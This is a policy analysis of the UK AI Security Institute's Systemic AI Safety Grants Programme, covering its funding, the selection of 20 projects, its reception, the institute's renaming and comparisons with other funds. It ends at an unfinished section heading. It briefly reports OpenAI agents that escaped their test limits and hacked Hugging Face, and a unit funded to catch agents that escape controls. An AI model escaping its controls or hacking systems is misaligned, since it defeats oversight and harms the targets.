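# How the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme Was Received and Judged

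## What was the programme, and what did it fund?

The Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme was a British government scheme that paid researchers to study how society can withstand the risks of artificial intelligence. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 with up to £8.5 million in funding. Twenty projects received grants in the first round.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the programme. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its core work is testing the most advanced AI models before their makers release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to compel access, so it relies on the makers' goodwill.

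### Systems instead of models

Before the grants, AISI had looked mainly at the models themselves, including how someone might misuse one or what harm one might do by accident. *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the guidance the UK government published with the launch, argued that this left out half of the problem, since the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which a model operates. Systemic AI safety is the study and reduction of the risks that arise from using AI across society, beyond what a single model can do.

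The clearest example of systemic work comes from the UK government's launch announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Intervening on the platforms that spread fake images counts as systemic, while changing the AI models that generate them does not. A platform measure can catch a fake image whichever model made it, even if the model's maker took no precautions.

The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* gave applicants a similar test. The call excluded further training to make a model's answers more factual, but it covered research on how users can come to trust legitimate content even while AI output stays unreliable. The institute divided work on cyber-attacks in the same way. Its evaluations test whether a model can help an attacker, while systemic research examines how exposed critical infrastructure is to such attacks and how to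 reduce that exposure.

The distinction between testing models and studying systemic safety is less clear for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. Testing an agent is much like testing a model. But AISI expected agents to interact with one another more and more over the next two to five years, the time frame it set for the whole call, and those interactions can cause problems that can't be found in any single agent. AISI therefore included infrastructure for agents in its suggested topics, alongside how insurers price AI risk, over-reliance on AI, and ten groups of sectors ranging from education to food, water and energy.

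### The offer

The government opened applications in October 2024 and split the money into phases. Phase one was worth £4 million and would fund around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The other £4.5 million would become available "in due course". Twenty grants of £200,000 would use the whole £4 million, so any larger award in the first phase would have required AISI to give other projects less or fund fewer of them.

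The programme offered seed grants, which were small awards for exploring an idea, to be spent within 12 months. The call, reproduced for Cambridge researchers in C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, also offered access to a community of experts and computing resources for projects that needed them. The AI Safety Institute promised "more substantial awards" in future rounds but gave no figure for them. Its list of answers for applicants, also titled *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, said that more information on how to reach phase two funding would come later.

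A project's leader had to be based in the UK and employed by an organisation that could hold the grant, such as a university, business, charity or government body, so a researcher with no employer could not apply alone. Foreign co-leads were welcome, and up to 30 per cent of a grant, or £60,000 of a full award, could go to partners abroad.

The conditions were fairly strict for grants of this size. Grantees had to send AISI quarterly progress reports and a final report, and attend its workshops. They kept the intellectual property in their work but had to make every reasonable effort to publish it, and to release any software under an open-source licence. AISI allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances under equality law, so a team could not get more time just because it had hired late.

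At the launch, the government named UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as delivery partners. In the October announcement, it named two bodies within UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which funds business innovation. It did not mention the Turing, where a team later won one of the grants.

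AISI set three goals for phase one:

- to develop an initial understanding of the risks from deploying frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, in key sectors;
- to build a wider research community around those risks;
- to identify promising mitigations that it could promote in later phases.

These are the programme's own standard of success, and it is a modest one, because a year of exploratory research could meet all three without making any hospital or bank measurably safer. AISI was more specific in its answers to applicants, where it gave the "primary success criteria" for phase one as finding promising directions for larger phase two grants and forming a shared understanding of the field. Meeting the first criterion is much less useful if the larger grants are never made.

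Two other statements of purpose affect how to judge the results. The aims in the official listing, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, included funding "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". After choosing the winners, the AI Security Institute restated the objectives more ambitiously on its grants page. They now included creating methods that ensure AI systems operate "safely and predictably at scale", which is much harder than identifying promising mitigations. Twenty one-year projects would almost certainly fall short of that objective, so the three original goals are the fairer test.

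### From 300 applications to 20 grants

The programme received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations, according to *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners. EPSRC and Innovate UK led the three-step assessment.

The first stage was a sift by outside reviewers. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), an open call for reviewers, invited people from research, industry and the voluntary sector to score applications during a single week, and estimated that this would take each of them about three hours. More than 150 reviewers took part, and they cut the field from 300 applications to 82. If each reviewer spent three hours, each application received about an hour and a half in total, divided among everyone who read it. This was a quick reading, and applicants had so far supplied only an approximate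 budget. AISI had also reserved the right to choose partly at random at this stage, but when it announced the results, it did not say whether it had.

The 82 remaining applicants then had to send detailed budgets and information about their partners. An expert panel assessed their proposals on merit and potential impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel.

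AISI, a government body, made the final selection from a shortlist chosen by outside experts. Under its rules for applicants, it had to base its choice on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives, which left it some freedom to shape the set of grants as a whole. Fewer than 7 per cent of applications succeeded, though about one in four shortlisted teams won a grant.

### The 20 projects

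The funded projects ranged from trade union training to the security of computer operating systems. Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham is close to a textbook case of systemic research. It aims to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them, which doesn't require work on the model itself. Macrae is an applied psychologist who contributed to the creation of England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, as Clark notes in *THIS Institute appoints Professor Carl Macrae to lead research on AI*. Macrae's *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* had already drawn on the work of air crash investigators for lessons on governing AI. The same reasoning applies to AI in healthcare. A biased diagnostic tool in wide use can harm patients in many hospitals at once, so properly investigating one failure may protect many people, provided that somebody has the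 job of investigating it and passing on the lesson.

The AISI grant extended research that other funders had already backed. Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* describes an earlier project, in 2023 and 2024, in which Macrae set out to map how organisations learn from failures of autonomous systems. The Lloyd's Register Foundation and a University of York programme funded that project.

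Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London, Work for AI Safety, focuses on people who work alongside AI. The university's staff page for Claudine Tinsman, a researcher on the project, describes research with union leaders, through the Trades Union Congress, to design frameworks for monitoring AI risks at work. The project aims to produce guidance for frontline staff. If it works, people who see a system go wrong every day, and who may have no way to report it, would be able to give early warning.

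The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, won a grant with a partner called Emlyn Square to study AI in high-hazard environments, where a failure can cause a major accident. Health and safety law sets objectives without prescribing methods, so it already covers AI, and whoever uses AI must assess the risk and reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. It is harder to say what that requires when AI helps keep an industrial process safe. HSE also writes guidance for the industries it regulates, so the team's findings can change practice more directly than a university department's usually can.

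Yali Du's project at King's College London is one of the more technical ones the programme funded. It tests whether common generative AI models cooperate with or exploit one another when they interact. King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) gives Du's example of two driverless cars turning into the same road from opposite sides. Even if neither car is faulty on its own, they can stop traffic if both give way too readily, or crash if both optimise only for a fast journey.

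In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), Richard Willis, a researcher who was about to join the project, gave the more everyday example of an AI assistant asked to book a doctor's appointment. The assistant could take the earliest slot or leave it for a patient who may be more urgently ill. Willis worried that competition would push developers towards assistants that always put their own user first, with bad results for everyone collectively. The project was to produce a set of tests that developers could run on their models. Although the method is model testing, the project studies a social harm, and AISI had listed cooperation between agents among its suggested topics.

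Adel Bibi's project at Oxford is nearer the edge of the definition. It concerns agents that use a computer on someone's behalf, for example to send emails or make bank transactions. The team planned to find ways to attack such agents, build evaluations and work towards certifying the agents as safe. This work is important, but much of it would fit within AISI's ordinary model testing. Another Oxford project, by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, on AI and hard choices, is also near the edge. Hawes explained in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that people already take life-changing decisions to AI systems that were not built with the nuances of such questions in mind. The project addresses this social problem by trying to improve the AI system, and AISI filed it under improvements to "AI decision theory".

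Judging roughly by title, about ten of the 20 projects look like research on people, professions and institutions. They include a King's College London project on whether maritime operators lose their skills as AI takes over their tasks, and one at the Turing on disinformation during security incidents. Five are technical studies of AI agents. Most of the rest are other technical work, such as an Imperial College London system for running AI models confidentially. The portfolio was thus more mixed than the fake-images example suggests, and a fair share of it dealt with the behaviour of AI systems themselves.

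It was also heavily academic. Seventeen of the 20 entries list a university first, and for three of those it is Oxford, which AISI would already have known about. The list also includes Coventry and Ulster universities, and Newtons Tree, which has a project on overseeing language models in clinical use. As for the key sectors in the first goal, the project titles cover health, finance, law and transport, but none mentions biosecurity, food or water, which AISI had given as examples.

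## Who praised it, who had doubts, and why?

Most of the people who publicly praised the programme had helped run it or had received funding from it. They may still be right, but their praise is weak evidence, and they all spoke before the projects had any results.

### Partners, a software company and grantees

The earliest praise came in the launch announcement, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. Ottoline Leyser, then chief executive of UKRI, called AISI's work "vital" and said the programme would bring safety research "right into the heart of government". She was praising a programme that UKRI was helping to deliver.

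Helen Margetts, director of public policy at the Alan Turing Institute, was a little more careful. Margetts hoped the programme would have "a significant impact" on Britain's ability to deal with threats from AI, and spoke in particular about changes to the information environment. Margetts can't count as an independent supporter, because the Turing was the other delivery partner and later won a grant. That grant, led by Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell, is for work close to the subject Margetts had raised. There is no sign that the Turing judged its own application, since the AI Security Institute mentioned no role for it in the assessment when explaining how the winners were chosen.

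Two other endorsements in the same announcement add little. Christopher Summerfield, AISI's research director, called the grants "a major step", but he was one of the programme's two leaders. François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, talked about Canada's own record on AI governance and did not mention the grants.

The change of government in July 2024 offers slightly better evidence. Peter Kyle, the new Labour technology secretary, inherited the scheme from the Conservatives and could have dropped it, but he opened it to applications. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that he did so to speed up the adoption of AI, which he said depended on public trust. Donelan had described the grants as the next stage of making AI safe, once AISI had its model tests in place. So ministers from both parties backed the programme, though Kyle did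 so largely because he thought it would help economic growth.

The only industry comment comes from Suzan Sakarya, a security strategy manager at the software company Jamf. In UKTN's *UK offers £8.5m for AI safety research grants*, Sakarya took the grants as a sign of the government's commitment to AI security and safety "across the board", and added that academia, government and business need to work together on the risks. Jamf was not a delivery partner and is not on the list of grantees, which makes Sakarya the most independent of the programme's admirers. But the comment dates from the launch, five months before AISI published the full call, and could apply to almost any public grant for AI safety.

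The grantees were pleased. Adel Bibi told the Oxford Robotics Institute that the grant would be "a major step forward" for research on the safety of AI agents. Nick Hawes, who directs the institute, was more modest and said his project was "taking the first steps" towards AI that can help people with hard choices. Both men were describing what the money would do for their own work, and neither said whether the programme as a whole was a good use of public funds.

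Oxford's page makes larger claims for the programme than its researchers do. It calls *Strengthening AI resilience* a "new national strategy" that sets out steps to build long-term resilience, which makes the programme sound much grander than it was. The document is an awards notice that explains how AISI chose the projects, lists them and congratulates the winners. It contains no targets, no timetable beyond the 12 months of the grants and no duties for anyone else in government.

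### The case for paying for research on deployment

The argument behind the praise is more persuasive than the praise itself, and it does not depend on who makes it. The fullest version is in *Safety first?*, an essay by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. In it, the institute criticised AISI's reliance on testing models as too narrow. The institute published the essay on 17 May 2024, five days before Donelan announced the grants, so it is not a verdict on the programme.

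After speaking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, the institute found several weaknesses in such tests. Developers can train a model on the questions that testers will ask it. A small change to a product after the test can override the safety features that the testers saw. The institute thinks the deepest problem is that safety isn't a property of the model alone. Someone who tests a drug or an aircraft engine knows fairly well how people will use it, so they can say whether it is safe. A laboratory test of GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app that another company builds on it, because that also depends on the app's setting and how its users behave.

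This last point supports a programme like AISI's. Better tests would remedy cheating, but if some harms arise only in a hospital or a courtroom, someone has to study those places.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the state should pay for this research because companies won't do enough of it. Evaluators told the institute that commercial incentives lead the big developers to prioritise testing for performance and reputational risks over problems that may matter more to society. Publicly funded research could counter this. The AI Security Institute made a more practical case in *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, arguing that knowing more about systemic risks would help governments and others choose what to invest in before the risks turned into severe harms.

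Both arguments seem sound, but neither shows that a small grants scheme is enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test products in use, including AI tools that the government was piloting. It also wanted new laws to let AISI and the regulators demand access to models and block unsafe products. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. The programme funded one regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, but gave nobody new powers, so a researcher who finds a dangerous product during a 12-month project can publish the finding but can't take the product off the market.

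### Should AISI be a funder at all?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri made the clearest argument against AISI giving out grants, writing in a personal capacity in *Tech Policy Press* in November 2026. They called AISI "highly effective" but worried about its future. In September 2026, the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that it needed other ways to be useful. They argued that in choosing them, AISI must not overstretch its technical staff and should do what only it can do instead of, for example, "becoming a research funder".

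The warning is part of one sentence and concerns the AI Security Institute (AISI) in general, not the systemic grants. It also came rather late, since AISI had been a funder since 2025, when it described the systemic grants as the first grant scheme it had delivered.

The objection applies less to the programme than one might expect, because AISI left most of the administrative work to EPSRC and Innovate UK. Shahar Avin, who led the programme with Summerfield, joined on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so AISI did not have to take anyone off model testing to fill that role.

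The grants still took some of AISI's time, and not only for the final selection. AISI told applicants that its programme officers, along with EPSRC's, would keep in regular contact with the winners and hold regular meetings for them. Much of this is work for programme managers, though, whereas Cavanaugh and Camilleri were concerned about scarce technical experts. AISI would also have to spend some time talking to the researchers if it wanted to use their research.

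The objection applies more strongly to AISI's next scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security. An AISI "Research Sponsor" works with each shortlisted applicant to improve the full proposal, typically over four to six weeks, which is the sort of demand on experts that Cavanaugh and Camilleri feared.

Their alternative to grant-making is also fairly similar to the systemic programme. They would like AISI to draw up a research agenda on neglected topics with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, and to help set the priorities. One of their topics is infrastructure for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do, and AISI's own list of suggested topics in 2024 included infrastructure for agents. Under both arrangements, AISI would supply the expertise and a specialist funder would handle much of the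 process. The disagreement is mostly about who should hold the budget and make the final decision, and UKRI could probably have done both with AISI as its adviser.

### The change of name

On 14 February 2025, after applications closed but before AISI announced the winners, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

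Critics did not believe both statements could be true. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He said it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan for them, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. He accepted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that national security was an essential duty, but said the country still needed to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical concerns.

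Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation AI Now, doubted in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) that AISI would do even the security work properly. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the new name achieved little because AISI had always dealt mainly with extreme risks. Bhatti would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

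All of these are judgements of the institute, and none of the four critics mentioned the grants.

The government replied ten days after the announcement, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its AI assurance work and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. On the same day Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, maintained that the new name reflected the priorities that AISI's staff had "always focussed on". Government evidence to a UK Parliament committee also states that equality and human rights law applies to AI as it does to any other technology.

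Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in February 2025 that the institute's focus had been on security from the start, but that is hard to defend. Four months earlier, he had promoted the systemic grants as part of a "rounded approach" to safety. The Independent recalled that Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, had wanted the institute to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Matt Clifford, who worked on the Bletchley summit where Sunak launched the institute, told a House of Commons committee that unacceptable bias was a safety risk.

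Kyle and Bhatti were right, however, about where most of AISI's effort had gone. When the government announced the grants in May 2024, it said they would "broaden the Institute's remit" to cover effects on society. It would not have needed to say this if AISI had already been doing much of this work. The grants were the main evidence that AISI had widened its interests and would have been Kyle's best answer to Birtwistle, so it is odd that he mentioned them in neither the letter nor the statement.

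The grants would have been a good answer to Birtwistle and Bhatti because AISI kept them. The awards it announced under its new name included two projects on privacy, two on false information, and several on jobs and skills at work, which covers a fair part of what Birtwistle and Bhatti thought AISI was giving up. However, no project title mentions bias, discrimination or the environment. The winners had also applied in 2024, before the change, so the awards show that AISI honoured an existing plan, but not that it would have started the same programme a year later.

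Other evidence about AISI's later intentions is mixed. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute described a new Societal Resilience Team, whose job is to monitor how people use frontier AI in different settings and advise the government on the risks, partly using social science methods. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, also included research on societal resilience. But in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, where Macrae holds one of the grants, complained in November 2025 that AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with the "obscure" phrase "societal resilience", and that its research agenda left little room for such work. Rachovitsa's claim that AISI now focuses only on security risks is too strong, given what the new team does.

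Rachovitsa's broader worry about priorities is harder to dismiss. Answering a parliamentary question about AI's risks and its impact on society, the minister Narayan described AISI's role as building evidence on security risks (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When the government promised AISI more money in October 2026, it spoke of "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats" (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Hürriyet Daily News).

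Societal research still had a sponsor after the name change. AISI dropped research on bias, though Kyle could name another scheme for it. Outside researchers who study AI's wider effects on society are in a less certain position, because AISI now has its own team for part of that subject and its next fund was mainly for security.

### Why so few outsiders judged it

Apart from Sakarya's brief comment, nobody outside the programme seems to have published a verdict on it. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* quoted only Donelan and Summerfield on the grants, and the magazine's October report quoted only Kyle and Hogarth. CSER, Avin's centre at Cambridge, announced his secondment without giving an opinion of the programme. In a letter to the AI minister, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of Onwurah's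 committee asked about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and about a conflict of interest at ARIA, but not about the grants.

One likely reason is that the programme involved so many of the people qualified to judge it. Hundreds of people had applied for its grants or reviewed the applications, in a field that AISI described as emerging. Grantees who report to AISI every quarter and unsuccessful applicants who hope for money from phase two have little to gain from criticising the programme in public. This is a guess about motives, and no applicant has said this.

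Timing probably mattered too. At the launch, commentators had only a sum of money and a general idea to discuss, and by the time AISI announced the winners, its critics were writing about its new name. Seed grants are also a minor subject for a parliamentary committee that can ask about an escaped AI agent instead.

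## Was it large enough, beside AISI's budget and other public schemes?

No one who commented on the programme called it too small. According to published figures, phase one cost about 6 per cent of AISI's annual budget, which seems reasonable for a first look at a new subject. The £4.5 million left for phase two was too little to fund much more work on many of the projects.

### The grants as a share of AISI's budget

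DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, though actual spending may differ. Phase one is best compared with the 2025/26 budget, because AISI had planned to award the grants in February 2025, as Computer Weekly reported, and the projects were to last 12 months. If the £4 million for phase one came out of AISI's main budget, it was about 6 per cent of that year's total.

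The full £8.5 million is harder to compare because the government never said how many years it would cover. Spread over 2025/26 and 2026/27, it would have been just under 7 per cent of AISI's budget for those two years. It is less than 3 per cent of the budget for all five years in the plan. Either figure suggests that the grants were a secondary but real part of the work of an institute that mainly tests models.

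AISI could probably have afforded phase two. The remaining £4.5 million was 7.5 per cent of AISI's £60 million budget for one year. But DSIT meant the £60 million to maintain AISI's current operations, so any new round of grants would have had to compete with existing work. By contrast, the budget of ARIA, another public science body, will rise from £220 million to £400 million a year over the same period, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*.

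HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced an additional £120 million for AISI, as much as two years of its planned budget. The chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget four days later. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards. It did not mention grants to outside researchers or say over how many years AISI would receive the funding.

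### What 300 applications show

If 300 applicants had each asked for the £200,000 maximum, their requests would have totalled £60 million. That is 15 times the money in phase one and equal to AISI's planned budget for a year.

The £60 million figure is not very informative, because some teams will have asked for less than the maximum, and a request for money isn't proof that a project deserves it. The Alignment Project, a larger fund that AISI launched in July 2025, offered up to £1 million per project and drew more than 800 applications. The same calculation would put demand for that fund at an absurd £800 million.

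The success rate of under 7 per cent has a similar weakness. AISI decided in advance to fund around 20 projects, so the rate depended almost entirely on how many teams applied. It would have been the same whether 25 or 250 of the proposals were excellent. Working out how many good proposals AISI turned away would require knowing how many the expert panel considered worth funding, which AISI does not appear to have published.

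The shortlist is a better guide, because outside reviewers had read the 82 proposals on it and preferred them to the rest. Funding all of them at the maximum would have cost £16.4 million, nearly twice the £8.5 million the government had promised for the whole programme. Some of the 82 were presumably weak, and the quick first sift probably removed some good proposals. Still, AISI could have funded 42 projects, about half of the shortlist, if it had spent the full £8.5 million at once, though it would then have had nothing left for larger awards.

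More money doesn't necessarily make a fund less competitive. The Alignment Project had several times phase one's budget, yet it funded only 60 projects, at most 7.5 per cent of those that applied. It was open worldwide, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* counts applicants from 42 countries. The systemic programme drew its 300 or so applications from teams with a UK-based leader. That is a lot of interest for a new subject, and it shows that many more researchers wanted to do this work than the programme could fund.

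The second fund supported a larger share of its shortlisted applicants. AISI funded 60 of the 101 alignment proposals it shortlisted, whereas 62 of the 82 teams shortlisted for the systemic programme prepared detailed budgets and got nothing.

### Seed grants need something to grow into

The obvious defence of the programme's size is that seed grants are supposed to be small. When nobody knows which questions in a field matter most, funding 20 cheap studies is probably better than funding two expensive ones, because much of the value of the small studies is in showing what to fund next. A £200,000 grant can support a small team for a year. It could pay for interviews with workers or a prototype test for AI agents, but not for tracking how several hospitals use AI over many years.

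This is a good defence of the size of each grant but a weaker one of their number, because 40 seed grants are as easy to justify as 20. It also relies on a second round. At the programme's launch, the government said the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and could receive more money, as Computer Weekly reported in May 2024.

The £4.5 million set aside for later phases was too little to give many projects large grants. Split equally among all 20 projects, it would have come to £225,000 each, hardly more than the first grant and less per year if the work lasted longer. It would have covered nine awards of £500,000, or four of £1 million, the most that the Alignment Project gave.

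Seed funding is partly meant to weed out weaker projects, and nine good ones out of 20 would have been a respectable result. But the first round covered at least half a dozen subjects, so nine awards would have meant one or two per subject. To fund more projects per subject, AISI would have needed either a much narrower second round or more money than the government had announced.

### The money AISI gave to security and alignment

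The Challenge Fund was slightly larger than phase one. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gives its budget as £5 million, which is enough for 25 grants at the £200,000 maximum. The fund covers four security challenges, including protecting critical systems from failure, preventing misuse and keeping humans in control of AI that acts on its own.

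There is some overlap with systemic safety. For both schemes, the AI Security Institute gives financial markets, healthcare and energy grids as examples of places where AI could cause serious disruption. A study of how an AI failure spreads through a power grid might have suited either one.

The terms differ, however. The Challenge Fund is open to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, whereas a British business could hold a systemic grant. AISI also pays Challenge Fund grantees at the end of the project, once it has approved a final report, although it may agree to earlier milestone payments. Many small charities, unlike large universities, could not pay salaries for a year while waiting for the money.

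The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control, is on a different scale. It began with over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants.

AISI's accounts conflict on whether £27 million is the size of the fund or the amount awarded. Its February announcement called the sum "total funding available", and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also described it as available, with a second round due that summer. But the fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, states that "over £27 million were awarded" in the first round. It also says AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so AISI may have put money meant for a second round into the first. That is only a guess, and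 it is safer to treat £27 million as the size of the fund. If AISI did award all of it, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the largest possible systemic grant.

Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funders, the British public bodies UKRI and ARIA, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The announcements do not give AISI's share, so it would be wrong to conclude that the British government spent three times as much on alignment as it had promised for systemic safety.

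The list of backers matters for where public money should go. AI companies have an interest in models that do what they are told, and some will help to pay for that research. They have much less reason to pay for a study of how ships' crews lose their skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument implies that public money should go first to work that companies neglect. By that standard, systemic safety had the stronger claim, but phase one was the smallest of AISI's three funds.

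The Alignment Project does little to fill that gap. Two of the three projects that AISI picked out to show its range are about building better AI. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the results of training easier to predict. The third project is closer to systemic work. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and information could help to control AI, including the design of institutions around systems already in use. But their aim is still to govern the AI's behaviour, which has little in common with work such as training union representatives to spot risks in the workplace.

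### Beside ARIA and the rest of the field

All the published comparisons are about the Alignment Project. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* said that the sum "pales in comparison" to the £59 million for Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. The systemic programme's full £8.5 million was smaller still, at about a seventh of the Safeguarded AI funding, and phase one was about a fifteenth.

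Transformer's other comparison is more favourable to the programme. By its count, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is roughly £9 million at the article's exchange rate, close to the £8.5 million the British government promised for systemic safety. The government's money was meant to last longer than a year, but it was still a substantial sum in such a small field.

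| Scheme | Total | Size of awards | Announced | Subject | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants, phase one | £4m | Up to £200,000 for 12 months | May 2024 | Risks from using AI across society | UK government |
| Systemic grants, all phases as promised | £8.5m | "More substantial" after phase one | May 2024 | The same | UK government |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | March 2025 | AI security, including critical systems | UK government |
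| Alignment Project | £15m, later £27m | £50,000 to £1m | July 2025 | Making AI act as intended | Governments, companies and charities |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | – | 2024 | Mathematical guarantees of safety | UK government, through ARIA |

Of these schemes, only the systemic programme focused mainly on AI's effects on society, though about half of its projects were technical. The Challenge Fund also allows some research on these effects.

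Researchers could also seek funding from UKRI, which is far larger than AISI. Feryal Clark, then AI minister, told Parliament in October 2024 that UKRI had allocated more than £1 billion to AI research, and mentioned the systemic grants in the same answer. The grants programme's £8.5 million is less than 1 per cent of that sum. Much of the £1 billion has little to do with safety, since it also covers doctoral training and the Alan Turing Institute, but it includes Responsible AI UK and BRAID, two programmes on AI's place in society. Social scientists who did not win one of AISI's 20 grants could therefore apply to other public funders.

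By late 2026 the government was spending much larger sums on some of the same problems. The October Budget included £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*) and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Most of this money will pay for operations, so it is not directly comparable with research grants. The closest match is the £10 million a year that the Treasury announced for understanding how AI will change jobs and industry, which is more each year than the systemic programme was promised for all its subjects together.

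## Was it fast, and what came of it?

The programme was slow to start. AISI named the winners roughly nine to twelve months after Donelan announced it, and for nearly five of those months nobody could apply. Only a few publications so far are visibly connected to the grants, and the second phase does not appear to have opened.

### Where the time went

In its guidance of 22 May 2024, the UK government said that AISI would invite proposals "shortly". AISI and its partners opened the call almost 21 weeks later, on 15 October, and gave researchers six weeks to apply, until 26 November. Applicants who waited for AISI's webinar on 6 November, which *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024) advertised to businesses in Northern Ireland, had less than three weeks left.

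The timetable for choosing the winners was much tighter. The AI Safety Institute told applicants they would hear by mid-December whether they had passed the first sift. Those who passed had until 9 January, over Christmas, to send detailed budgets. The UK government planned to confirm the winners at the end of January 2025 and award the first grants in February.

AISI announced the 20 awards under its new name, the AI Security Institute, so the announcement came no earlier than 14 February 2025. It came no later than 9 May, when King's College London reported its own two awards. The projects may have begun fairly early in that period, because AISI described them on its grants page as already under way while it was still inviting people to a webinar on 11 March. However, it may have updated only one part of the page.

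Secondary accounts give different dates for the awards. Werner (2024) dated them to February 2025 in *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, a company blog post updated in September 2025. Cummings (2026) presented them as news on 2 March 2026, at least nine months late, in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*.

| Date | Step | Days since the announcement |
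|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Donelan announces the programme | 0 |
| 4 July 2024 | General election | 43 |
| 15 October 2024 | Applications open | 146 |
| 26 November 2024 | Applications close | 188 |
| Mid-December 2024 | Results of the first sift due | About 207 |
| 9 January 2025 | Detailed budgets due | 232 |
| End of January 2025 | Decisions due | 254 |
| Between 14 February and 9 May 2025 | AISI announces the 20 awards | 268 to 352 |

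The public announcement of the winners therefore came between two and 14 weeks after the planned date for decisions. AISI may have told the winners privately before then, so the decisions themselves may have been on time. Even if everything had gone to plan, the wait for the call to open would have taken up 57 per cent of the time between the programme's announcement and the decisions.

### The election and peer review

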